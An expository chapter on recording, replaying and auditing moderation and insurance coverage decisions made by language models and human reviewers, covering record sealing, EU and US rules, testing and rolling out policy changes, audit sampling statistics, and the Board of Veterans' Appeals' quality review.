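In August 2026 Brown reported a replay experiment with Quipu. In a scripted simulation, programs tried to write facts into the database, and a set of rules accepted or refused each attempt. The script amended one rule partway through. Brown then replayed all 56 recorded decisions, 50 approvals and 6 denials.

The old rule, applied to the data as it stood at the time, reproduced all 50 approvals, but all 50 failed under the amended rule. An auditor who had only the current rules would have concluded that the system had wrongly approved every case.

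Brown could confirm which rules had been in force for all six denials, but he couldn't apply them again because Quipu discards the attempted data when it refuses a write and keeps only the verdict. He describes this as a deliberate feature of the design.

If a platform deletes every copy of a post when it removes the post, it can later replay its decisions to leave posts up, but not the removals that users appeal. Similarly, an insurer needs to keep the clinical notes behind a refused knee scan at least as much as those behind an approved one.

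The counts are neat partly because one person designed the database, the rules and the simulation. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, and a real amendment would usually reverse only some of the old decisions. The experiment shows that replay works when the store keeps everything the rule needs, but it is weaker evidence about cases that language models and people decide.

### What replay can't recover

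Some context disappears even if the platform saves a copy of the post. The pill photo might have been a reply to a friend's joke that the friend has since deleted, or the caption might have used slang that had a different meaning at the time. The platform can also save the surrounding thread, but not everything a well-informed reviewer knew that day.

Models can also become unavailable. Once a vendor retires a model, a platform that rented it can't run it, and the recorded output is the only evidence of what the model did. Running the successor is useful for seeing how today's model would decide, but it doesn't explain the old decision. In Wu and colleagues' system, each record identifies the exact build of the checking software, but the hospital also has to keep a working copy of that build. A platform that rents a model would need to negotiate continued access in the contract or use a model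 whose files it holds.

The same model may give different answers to the same input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Small differences in how the hardware groups and processes requests can also change a result. If the model removes a post in 14 of 20 reruns, a single rerun would have contradicted an original removal about 30% of the time, so the auditor should report the share of reruns that end in removal. Twenty reruns without a removal don't show that the model never removes the post, since a model that removes it 14% of the time would produce that result in about one of every 20 sets of 20 reruns.

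Human judgment is the hardest part of a past decision to repeat. The original reviewer may remember the case or have received new training, and a different reviewer makes a new decision. When Grossman reviewed ten of her own most doubtful e-discovery rulings, she reached the same decision in only five. An auditor can therefore test a reviewer's decision against the policy but can't reproduce it. If two specialists who haven't seen the first decision also disagree with each other, the case was probably hard, and it would be unfair to call the reviewer's answer an error. The reason the reviewer recorded at the time is the best evidence of what they were thinking, unless they just picked the first option on a menu.

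### Sealing the record and the policy

An auditor also has to trust that the record is genuine. Anyone who can edit it can make a bad decision look correct by changing the policy version or the reason. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only allows additions, a log that links its entries with hashes, and entries with digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

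ClinGuard combines linked hashes with signatures. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain that follows. In the developers' test, checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. But an administrator who controls the log and the checking software could replace both. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to regularly publish the newest hash to an outside witness. Anyone can then compare the log with the hashes the witness holds.

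A platform can protect its policy by publishing a hash of it, as it might for withheld guidance in a change log. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more secure version called a *cryptographic commitment*. The platform adds a long random number to the policy text before hashing it, and later reveals both so that others can check them against the hash. Outsiders can't recover the text from the hash, and the platform can't in practice find a different text that matches it.

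The random number protects short secrets. Without it, somebody could discover a confidential threshold by hashing 0.90, 0.91 and so on until one matched.

Suppose the platform publishes a commitment to its internal guidance on 28 February, and in June a user claims that the platform invented the ban on gifts after removing her post. The platform can show the guidance to a judge without revealing it to drug sellers. If the hashes match, the judge knows that the text existed by 28 February and has not changed since.

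The judge still doesn't know whether the platform applied this text to the user's post. To establish that, Kroll and colleagues add a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The decision maker commits to the policy and the inputs, then proves that applying one to the other produces the announced outcome. This method suits a fixed formula much better than a language model with billions of parameters, and it can't prove how a human reviewer reached her decision.

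Kroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with *procedural regularity*, meaning that the decision maker fixed its procedure in advance and applied the same one to everyone. A commitment can't prove that the policy is fair or lawful, or that the inputs were true, so a forged photo or a wrong diagnosis would pass unnoticed. A dishonest platform could also seal two versions of the policy and later open whichever suits it. Preventing this would require the platform to publish its commitments in a numbered public list, with one for each version and effective date.

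### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to hosting services generally since 17 February 2024. The statement must include the term the service relied on, the relevant facts, and whether the service used automated means to find the content or decide the case. The service therefore has to keep at least this information until it sends the statement.

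A replay needs the prompt, the model version, the score and a record of whether the reviewer saw the score, but Article 17 doesn't require the statement of reasons to include any of these. It also applies only to restrictions. When the reviewer mistakenly left the pill post up, the platform didn't have to send the post's author a statement, so an archive of these statements would not include that mistake.

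Separately, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different requirement. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

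The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary content moderation but includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, so a European public health insurer could be covered. Even if the insurer is covered, its logs could satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for replaying decisions. The article lists purposes for logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention the version of an organisation's own review policy.

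Since January 2026, CMS's Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule (2024) has required Medicare Advantage plans in the United States to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation for anything other than drugs. A doctor who receives a reason such as "six weeks of physiotherapy not documented" knows what to send next. An auditor would still need the policy version to check whether the physiotherapy condition was valid on the day of the refusal.

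### How long to keep the record

A full decision record can contain medical notes, private messages and photos of people who never used the platform. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that thorough record-keeping can conflict with privacy. They suggest running the contested decision again under observation instead of storing every event, but a rerun still requires the input and a working copy of the system. Nian and colleagues list redaction, selective recording and restricted access as remedies, but do not show which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

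Splitting the record seems sensible. The organisation can keep the versions, times, clause and outcome for years because they contain relatively little personal information. It can put the photo, caption and clinical notes in a separate encrypted store, log every access, and delete them after the appeal period. If the permanent log contains only hashes of those files, deleting the files doesn't break the chain, although a hash linked to a person may still count as personal data.

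The deletion date should fall some time after the complaint period ends. European users have at least six months to complain about a removal, so a platform that deletes the post at six months may have nothing to review when a complaint arrives on the last day. Keeping posts for nine months would leave time to handle such a complaint, and the platform would have to keep disputed cases until the dispute ends. It might also keep a small random sample for longer, with tight limits on access, because otherwise nobody could replay older decisions that users didn't contest.

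Redaction has to take the policy into account. If a privacy tool deletes the phone number and the street corner from "30 left, 555 0142, corner of Mill Road", an auditor might see only "30 left" under a photo of tablets and conclude that the reviewer was wrong to remove the post.

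## Testing a new version and putting it into use

Decision records are also useful before a rule takes effect, because an organisation can test the new policy version on its past cases. Suppose the committee of the insurer that requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan approves a new sentence saying that home exercises count towards the six weeks only if a physiotherapist prescribed them. At that point the model, the reviewers' training and the gold set still follow the old version.

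### Relabelling the gold set

The policy's experts start with the gold set, because the later tests depend on it. They find the cases that mention home exercises and decide them again, but keep the old labels for anyone who audits an earlier decision.

They should also relabel some cases that the change isn't supposed to affect, without looking at the existing answers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave Govern, their software for approving AI agents' actions, on 150 constructed cases. They first gave each case a provisional label of allow, deny, or send to a person for review. Two independent annotators, who couldn't see those labels, agreed with each other on every case but with the developers on only 120. In the other 30, the developers had chosen review and the annotators chose allow. A team that relies only on its own labels can easily mistake its members' shared caution for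 what the policy requires.

### Reading the decision diff

Next, the insurer draws a random sample of 10,000 past requests, and the model decides each one under both the old version and the new one. The list of cases whose outcome changes is the *decision diff*. Comparing the new answers with the recorded decisions would be quicker but misleading, because people made many of those decisions and some of the differences would only reflect reviewers' mistakes.

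Suppose the new version denies 120 requests that the old one approved, and approves 30 that the old one denied. If the insurer handles a million requests a month and they resemble the sample, it can expect these changes:

| Change | In the sample | Per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly denied | 120 | 12,000 | 10,000–14,300 |
| Newly approved | 30 | 3,000 | 2,100–4,300 |

The ranges allow only for chance in drawing the sample, not for doctors learning the new rule and starting to write "prescribed by a physiotherapist" in their notes.

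The overall denial rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points because the new approvals offset some of the new denials. The insurer still needs enough staff to handle all of the denials. If a qualified professional spends ten minutes on each, the extra 12,000 denials would take 2,000 hours a month, which is the work of about twelve full-time clinicians.

Somebody should read all 150 cases, which takes about a day and a half at five minutes each. They might find this:

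| Outcome and type of case | Cases | Per month | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied: home exercises that no physiotherapist prescribed | 90 | 9,000 | Yes |
| Denied: suspected fractures, which the policy exempts | 27 | 2,700 | No |
| Denied: physiotherapy recorded in Spanish notes | 3 | 300 | No |
| Approved: home exercises that a physiotherapist prescribed | 24 | 2,400 | Yes |
| Approved: patients who refused physiotherapy | 6 | 600 | No |

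The committee wanted to change only the outcome for home exercises. The other 36 changes were unintended, and at full volume they would affect 3,600 patients a month. Most happened because an engineer tidied up the prompt while adding the new sentence, and the model now often fails to apply the exception for fractures.

The totals would have hidden this, because the committee expected somewhat more denials and a rise of 0.9 points looks like confirmation that the release works. Spot checks aren't reliable either. Someone who reads a random 20 of the 120 new denials has a 58% chance of seeing none of the three with Spanish notes. It helps if the experts write down which kinds of cases should change, and roughly how many, before they open the diff. Otherwise they may find reasons to accept whatever changes they see.

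*CoPE* (2025), which presents a moderation model, likewise limits review to the samples whose labels differ between two versions of a policy. This saves a lot of reading, but it misses any case that both versions get wrong, so the gold set is still necessary.

A random sample can also miss rare cases. If a type of request comes up once in 20,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none, even though the insurer sees 50 a month. The experts should add examples of known rare types by hand and leave those examples out of the monthly projection.

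### Noise and wording

Some of the 150 changes may have nothing to do with the policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely under a written policy. When the models received the same input twice, between 0.7% and 6.8% of paired answers differed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. In a sample of 10,000, that would mean between 70 and 680 differences without any change to the policy. Many of the test cases were deliberately ambiguous, so routine insurance requests would probably produce fewer of these differences.

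The insurer can measure its own noise by running the old version twice, then run each version three times and compare the majority answers. This is affordable. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 to judge 4,000 social media posts with policy text in the prompt. At that price, the 60,000 decisions would cost about $735, though long medical notes would cost more.

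Wording is a harder problem, because rewording a policy can change decisions even when its meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues tested rewrites of their policy, each of which three annotators confirmed was equivalent to the original. Moving the exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of decisions beyond the noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large, recent model in the study, showed no extra changes, so better models may solve much of this problem.

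The researchers also added irrelevant details such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of decisions changed, depending on the model, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The model with the highest figure was also the noisiest, so the details probably didn't cause all of its changes. Still, it seems wise to keep the release identifier in the decision record and out of the text given to the model.

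When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, the same models changed 32% to 71% of their decisions, almost all in the expected direction. But a decision diff doesn't show whether a case changed because of the rule or the layout. To separate the two, the insurer can first run the old rules in the new layout. If the fracture cases already change in that run, the new sentence didn't cause the change.

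### Three ways to move a model to the new policy

| Method | Speed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new labels | Usually the slowest | Labelling, training and a full round of tests | Labels made under the old version stay in the training data |
| Edit the prompt | Minutes, plus testing | A higher price for each decision | The new wording changes unrelated decisions |
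| Edit a library of precedents | Hours or days | Finding and relabelling the affected cases | Overlooked precedents still count towards the old outcome |

**Retraining.** Suppose that when the platform bans giving away prescription drugs, its training data contains 2,000 gift offers that reviewers labelled as permitted under the old version. The team adds 500 gift offers labelled as violations. The classifier now has four permitted examples for every violation, so it will probably give the next gift offer a violation score of about 0.2. The outdated labels are hard to spot because they were correct when reviewers applied them.

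Labels made under one policy can be wrong under another. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image moderation model, gives examples of images that an older dataset classed as sexual, violent or illegal but that didn't violate the developers' own policy. These were two different policies, but two versions of one policy can conflict in the same way.

Relabelling all the old data is often impractical, but a decision diff can shorten the job. If a language model applies both versions of the policy to 100,000 training examples and the outcome changes for 1.5% of them, people have to relabel only those 1,500, which takes 25 hours at a minute each. This method still misses examples that the language model misreads under both versions.

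Retraining can still be worthwhile. The gpt-oss-safeguard model classifies content under whatever policy the user supplies, but OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on a given task. Such classifiers are also faster and cheaper to run. For a stable rule that applies to millions of posts, these advantages may justify the time retraining takes.

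**Editing the prompt** is the fastest method. OpenAI recommends simulating a new policy's decisions before the rollout. But its early tests suggest that its model works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that adding further policies reduces accuracy slightly. Majumdar and colleagues count 26,298 words in Meta's policy. Someone has to shorten a text that long, which means rewording it again.

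Leaving out the detail can also make a model agree less with people. When Majumdar and colleagues tested several models on posts from the social network Bluesky, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought them closer to human judgments. The researchers didn't test what happens when a policy changes, which they list as an open question.

**Editing precedents.** *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a system developed at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote social network. An extraction model condenses each post into a few quotations, a core claim and a topic. The system then finds the 16 most similar precedents in a library of 40,000. Each one that is similar enough to the post counts as one vote for its label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no precedent is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes,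 moderators search for the affected precedents and relabel them, without retraining a model or editing a prompt.

The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. New exemptions, such as one for posts that only express sadness about a lost relationship, changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The system's average recall, the share of posts at each level that it identified correctly, fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. The average recall of a model trained on labelled posts fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

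This comparison may be unfair, because the paper doesn't mention retraining that model after the change. Without retraining, the model would still be right about roughly 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same. Those correct answers would make up 61% of all posts, and it would get a few of the others right by chance. The reported 65.6% isn't far from that, so much of the gap could come from training on outdated labels. It is also unclear whether the prompted models received the exemptions. The new exemptions only lowered risk levels, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would handle a new ban.

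The library takes work to maintain. If a change affects a fifth of 40,000 precedents, moderators have to relabel 8,000 cases, which takes about 133 hours at a minute each. If they miss some and nine of the 16 cases nearest to a post still have the old label, the post gets the old outcome. The library also needs a balance of cases across labels. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%.

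Majumdar and colleagues put precedents directly into the prompt. With Gemini 3.5, this was about as accurate as using the written policy but cost 2.7 times as much. With GPT-5.6, it cost 32 times as much. The precedents were Bluesky's past decisions. In a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, the researchers agreed with only 83.7% of the labels, so a library built from such decisions would contain many errors from the start.

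### Running the new version in shadow

Past cases may differ from today's, so the next step is a *shadow run*, in which the new version runs on live cases but nobody acts on the results.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that monitors an AI agent. One of the monitor's rules looked for suspiciously repetitive descriptions, and on the first day in shadow mode it raised false alarms about star ratings, which repeat for good reason. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That is good evidence against false alarms, but it is no evidence that the monitor would catch a real problem. For that, the developers relied on a very small offline test.

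Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend four stages for introducing software like theirs:

1. Log the cases without deciding them.
2. Decide them in shadow, and have reviewers inspect the differences from existing practice.
3. Enforce only narrow, well-understood rules.
4. Enforce more rules once the decision diffs, the reviewers' workload and the handling of incidents are clear.

The insurer could begin the third stage with new approvals and keep the new denials in shadow a little longer, because a mistaken denial can harm a patient.

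The sequence is sensible, but the evidence for VeriWeave covers only its decisions, not this way of introducing it. On 60,000 synthetic cases it was 98.9% accurate and never allowed an action it should have stopped, but those cases were generated from the same kinds of rules it enforces. On the 150 cases with human labels it was only 80% accurate, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary language model. All of its errors were unnecessary referrals to a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many referrals can lead people to approve cases mechanically or bypass the software, so the insurer should count referrals during the shadow run.

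A shadow run produces no appeals and can't show how doctors or drug sellers will adapt to a new rule. For AI features in clinical software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends following the shadow run with a limited rollout and setting stopping criteria in advance. If the insurer starts with 5% of its requests, it should expect about 600 extra denials in a month. It could decide to stop the rollout if extra denials reach 720, just above the range that the sample predicted.

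OpenAI also suggests testing alternative policy definitions against each other on live cases. This is reasonable for two prompts that are meant to express the same rule. If the rules differ, patients with identical notes would get different answers by chance, which an insurer would find hard to justify.

### Switching over

Reviewers need training before the effective date, and the test at the end of it should consist mostly of cases that the new version changes. In the insurer's sample, 98.5% of outcomes stay the same, so a reviewer or model that still applies the old version could score 98.5% on a random test. Policy-flip tests, which change the rule and keep the case fixed, are a stricter check.

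A switch to a new policy version can fail without anyone noticing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's use of language models. Its servers fetch new rules separately and, if an update fails to load, keep using the last version that worked. This keeps the service running, but an old policy can stay in use after its replacement was due to take effect. The gateway therefore shows administrators which version someone has saved and which one the servers are enforcing, and a decision record needs to include the enforced version.

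There will also be a backlog. Suppose 8,000 requests are waiting when the new version takes effect, and the insurer judges each request by the version in force on the day it arrived. The old version then has to stay available until those requests are decided. To spare reviewers from keeping two policies in mind for all 8,000, the insurer can have the model apply both versions to each request. The outcome will probably differ for about 120. A few reviewers with the old text in front of them can decide those, and also check a random sample of the rest in case the model missed something.

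If the date of decision governs instead, the model should score the whole queue again, because the old scores determined which requests went to people. Managers also shouldn't speed up or hold back the queue to get the outcomes they prefer.

Reviewers and the model may still apply different versions temporarily. If the model switches on 1 March and the last reviewers finish their training on 14 March, some of those still untrained will overturn correct denials in between. The model will appear to have become less accurate, and if the reviewers' decisions go into the training data, they will add more stale labels. Ideally, the insurer should switch the model and all reviewers at the same time. If that isn't possible, it should let only trained reviewers handle requests that mention home exercises, and record which version each person applied. It should also exclude disagreements caused by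 the mismatch from the model's and reviewers' error rates.

### Watching appeals and keeping a way back

Patients don't appeal approvals, so from the first day the insurer should check a random sample of new approvals. It should also compare appeals over the newly denied types of request with what it predicted from the diff.

Going back to an old release requires keeping all of it. That is simple for a prompt, but for a library of precedents it means saving a copy of every label.

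Going back to the old software also brings back the old rule, which is no longer in force. Returning to that rule is a policy change and needs the same authority as any other. If the committee's sentence is sound and only the prompt is faulty, it would be better to send the affected requests to people until an engineer has fixed the prompt.

Neither step corrects the decisions already made. At a million requests a month, the new release handles about 100,000 requests in three days, resulting in some 1,200 new denials. The insurer can find these denials by running the old release on the same requests. It should then reopen the mistaken denials without waiting for an appeal, because some of those patients may have a fracture that nobody has scanned.

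## Auditing decisions against the policy in force

Once a policy version has governed real cases for a while, its owner needs to know how often reviewers and models deviate from it. Nobody can recheck every decision, so an auditor decides a sample of the cases again and uses the results to estimate the deviation rate for all of them. Suppose the platform audits version 7 of its drug rule, which banned gifts as well as sales and governed posts published from 1 to 14 March.

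### Choosing the decisions to check

The auditor first defines the *population*, the full set of decisions that her result will describe. Here it is the 100,000 decisions about posts from those two weeks that users reported, or automated detection flagged, as possible drug offers. She selects decisions by the date of the post because the platform uses that date to determine which policy version applies, so a decision made on 16 March can still fall under version 7. Offers that were neither reported nor flagged are outside this population, and estimating how common they are requires a separate random sample of all posts.

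She should draw the cases from the decision records, not the live site. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sample taken after moderation leaves out whatever the platform has already removed. It also cites research on Twitter in which about 2% of posts became unavailable each month.

Next she divides the population into three *strata*, groups that don't overlap: posts the system removed automatically, posts that reviewers decided, and posts that a language model cleared before they reached the queue. She could also divide them by language, but small strata give imprecise estimates. If she checks 20 Welsh posts and finds two deviations, the true deviation rate for Welsh posts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

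Software then picks cases at random within each stratum. The team under audit shouldn't choose them or learn in advance which ones they are.

### Deciding the cases again

Each auditor receives the text of version 7 and the post as the reviewer saw it. Auditors do not see the first decision, its reason or the model's score, because otherwise they would sometimes agree only out of deference. The stratum must also be hidden, since a label such as "removed automatically" reveals the first decision.

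Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people judge each case and a team of experts settle any disagreements. At three minutes per judgment, 1,000 cases would take two people 100 hours in total, plus the experts' time.

The auditor then compares the new outcomes with the recorded ones, and should compare the reasons as well. A reviewer who leaves up a photo of empty pill bottles because "there is no price" has reached the right outcome, but the same reasoning would lead them to leave up a real offer that lists no price.

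For each deviation, she uses the decision record to find out whether it began with the reviewer, the prompt, the model or an unclear rule. Suppose she finds 100 deviations in the reviewers' decisions, and 70 of them involve offers without a price and come from most of the team. Coaching a few individuals won't help much with those. The other 30 may be ordinary slips. Cases that the experts consider arguable go to the policy owner in a separate list.

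### Estimating the deviation rate

The auditor expects reviewers to deviate most, so she takes half of her sample from their decisions:

| Stratum | Decisions | Checked | Deviations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 30,000 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% |
| Decided by reviewers | 20,000 | 500 | 100 | 20.0% |
| Cleared by the language model | 50,000 | 250 | 14 | 5.6% |

She found 124 deviations in 1,000 cases, but 12.4% is the wrong answer, because half of the sample comes from a fifth of the decisions. She has to weight each stratum's rate by its share of the population. If W is that share, p the rate and n the number of cases checked, the estimate is the sum of W × p over the strata:

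0.3 × 4.0% + 0.2 × 20.0% + 0.5 × 5.6% = 8.0%

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to vary because of random sampling, is √Σ W²p(1 − p)/n. Here it is 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 6.3% to 9.7%.

A plain random sample of 1,000 would have had almost the same standard error for the total. The extra reviewer cases reduce the standard error of the reviewers' own rate from about 2.8 points to 1.8. If the auditor cares mainly about the total, she should make each stratum's sample proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), using rates from an earlier audit. That would mean sampling about 230, 315 and 455 cases, and the total would have a standard error of 0.8 points.

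The report should give the population, the policy version, the sample sizes and this range. It should also separate wrongful removals from missed violations.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they notice 90% of real deviations (the detection rate) but also object to 4% of correct decisions (the false-alarm rate). The rate they observe then mixes the two:

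observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If auditors report deviations in 8% of decisions, the corrected rate is (8 − 4) / (90 − 4), or about 4.7%. The correction is large because most decisions are correct. In 10,000 decisions, the auditors would find about 420 of 465 real deviations and raise about 380 false alarms. Nearly half of their findings would be wrong, so somebody should check each one again before it affects anyone's job.

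The correction can also change where the problem seems to be. If the auditors' error rates are the same in every stratum, the 4% for automatic removals consists entirely of false alarms, and the corrected rate there is zero. The corrected rate is 1.9% for posts the language model cleared and 18.6% for the reviewers. The correction raises the reviewers' share of all deviations from half to four-fifths.

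The platform can measure the auditors' error rates by mixing gold-set cases into their work, but it needs many of them. If the auditors wrongly object to 16 of 400 correct decisions, their false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 6.4%. That uncertainty alone puts the true deviation rate between 1.9% and 6.3%. Gold-set cases may also be easier than real ones, which would make auditors look more reliable than they are. If the auditors share the reviewers' habit of looking for a price, they could miss nearly all offers without one, so the gold set has to include such offers.

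### Judging the same decisions under two versions

Suppose that in April, when version 8 is in force, the auditor checks 1,000 decisions about posts from February. Version 6, which banned sales but allowed gifts, governed those posts. She judges every decision under both versions:

| | Right under version 8 | Wrong under version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under version 6 | 860 | 80 |
| Wrong under version 6 | 30 | 30 |

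The 860 decisions need no action.

The 80 posts are mostly gift offers that reviewers left up. The reviewers followed the rules they had, so their decisions are not deviations. The platform may still want to remove the posts now, without giving their authors a strike.

In the 30 decisions at the bottom left, reviewers removed gift offers before the ban existed. Someone who looks only at today's rules will think those decisions were correct. The posts can stay down, but any strikes issued for them should be removed.

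The last 30 decisions, such as those where reviewers left drug sales up, were wrong under both the policy in force at the time and the current one. The platform should correct these outcomes at once.

The deviation rate is 6%, the total of the bottom row. An auditor who had only version 8 would report 11%. She would blame reviewers for 80 correct decisions and miss half of the 60 real deviations. Even if the two rates matched, they could come from different cases.

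### Agreement, appeal reversals and accuracy

Organisations often quote other figures, such as agreement between reviewers, as if they were deviation rates. Agreement measures only consistency. Reviewers can agree perfectly while all making the same mistake, such as waiting for a price. Careful reviewers may also disagree because the rule is ambiguous.

The reversal rate on appeal covers only contested decisions. If users appeal 100 of 1,000 removals and win 40, the reversal rate is 40%, but that doesn't measure how many of the other 900 removals were wrong. Some reversals also don't reveal a mistake. An insurer that refuses a knee scan for lack of physiotherapy records may have applied its policy correctly, even if it approves the scan after the doctor sends the records.

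Only a comparison with the policy in force measures accuracy, and it is only as good as the auditors' reading of that policy.

*Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), a short paper from Google, describes methods for several of these questions. Its example uses synthetic data on 1,528 products, for which three reviewers each answered nine questions. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of products on which all reviewers gave the same answer.

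High agreement can arise by chance when one answer is very common. If two reviewers each leave up 90% of posts at random, they will agree on 82% of them. *Fleiss' kappa* allows for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so reviewers who agreed on 91% of those posts would score 0.5. Yang and colleagues show kappas for four of their questions. Three lie between 0.40 and 0.65, and the other is only 0.09, which they think may point to a badly designed question. (Their conclusion gives an "agreement rate" of 0.47 for the whole group, but that number matches the overall kappa, which is a different measure.)

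The paper uses a chi-square test to check whether the answers to a question are related to the final classification. An auditor could use this to test whether the answer to "Does the post name a price?" predicts removal under a rule that doesn't mention prices. A strong relationship would be a reason to look closer, but it wouldn't prove a deviation from the rule, since posts with prices are also more likely to be real offers. To compare teams' error rates, measured against known answers, the paper recommends a t-test for two teams and an analysis of variance for more.

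The paper also considers reviewers who can see a colleague's earlier decision. The cleanest test is to hide that decision from a random half of them. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose one team stops seeing earlier decisions and its deviation rate falls from 12% to 9%, while the rate in an unchanged team falls from 11% to 10%. The estimated effect of hiding earlier decisions is a fall of two percentage points, provided that both teams' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

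Because the data are synthetic, the example shows how to do the calculations but not how many real errors they would catch.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit can also produce a good accuracy figure without improving the decisions. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide appeals over disability payments and other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims.

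For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff attorneys checked the drafts and wrote to the judge if they found a legal error, so the judge could correct it before the Board issued the decision. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce reversals. In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare the reviewed drafts with the rest. Because the selection was random, any clear difference in later appeals or reversals would have been due to the review, but they found no appreciable effect on either.

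The review could only improve drafts in which the attorneys flagged an error, and they flagged few. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR opinion article by Ho and his co-author Marcus. The article says that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. It also says that when veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had called error-free, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. The first comparison is the stronger evidence, because the second covers only decisions that veterans chose to contest and so doesn't show that most "error-free" decisions were bad.

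Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. Each error the attorneys flagged helped a veteran but lowered the Board's accuracy rate. If the attorneys had applied the court's stricter standard, they would have corrected more drafts and made the Board look much worse. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and interpret the programme as the Board's way of placating Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames used to run the quality review office, so he knew the programme first-hand, but he had also designed a pilot for a different approach.

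Some of the same problems persisted in the Board's later reviews, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony to Congress from its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable". Judges could ignore their findings, and the Board didn't check whether anyone had corrected the drafts. In the 2022 financial year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals procedure, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

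These two figures are consistent because they describe different groups of decisions and are based on different standards. In the Board's data, about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials argued that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, which leaves the court free to send back almost any case. They may be right, but they hadn't analysed the underlying causes.

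The accuracy rate was hard to check because one official calculated it without written procedures and the Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. GAO had criticised the Board's sampling and calculations in 2002, and its *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) describes the first corrections. In *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), GAO also criticised the failure to measure how often equally competent adjudicators reached different decisions on the same evidence. In 2023 the Board rejected a recommendation to study consistency.

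A platform can avoid the Board's conflict of interest by not judging its audit team on the accuracy rate. It could instead judge the team by comparing its findings with independent appeal rulings on the same cases, and by recording how many wrong decisions somebody corrected. It should also leave some decisions out of the audit at random, as the Board did, because otherwise it can't tell whether auditing improves anything.

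### What Medicare collects from insurers

Outside audits could reduce this conflict, but many of them examine texts and procedures and never decide a case again.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers must now send CMS their internal coverage criteria every year. The first submission is due on 30 April 2026 and later ones on 28 February, according to CMS's *Part C Utilization Management (UM) Annual Data Submission*. The requirement covers only criteria for services that need prior authorisation. CMS left out criteria that insurers use only for other reviews, such as checking a bill after treatment, according to *Finalized Medicare Part C Utilization Management Annual Data Submission* (Scott, 2025).

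This submission can show CMS that an insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan. It does not test decisions or procedures, so it cannot show whether the insurer applied that condition correctly to anyone.

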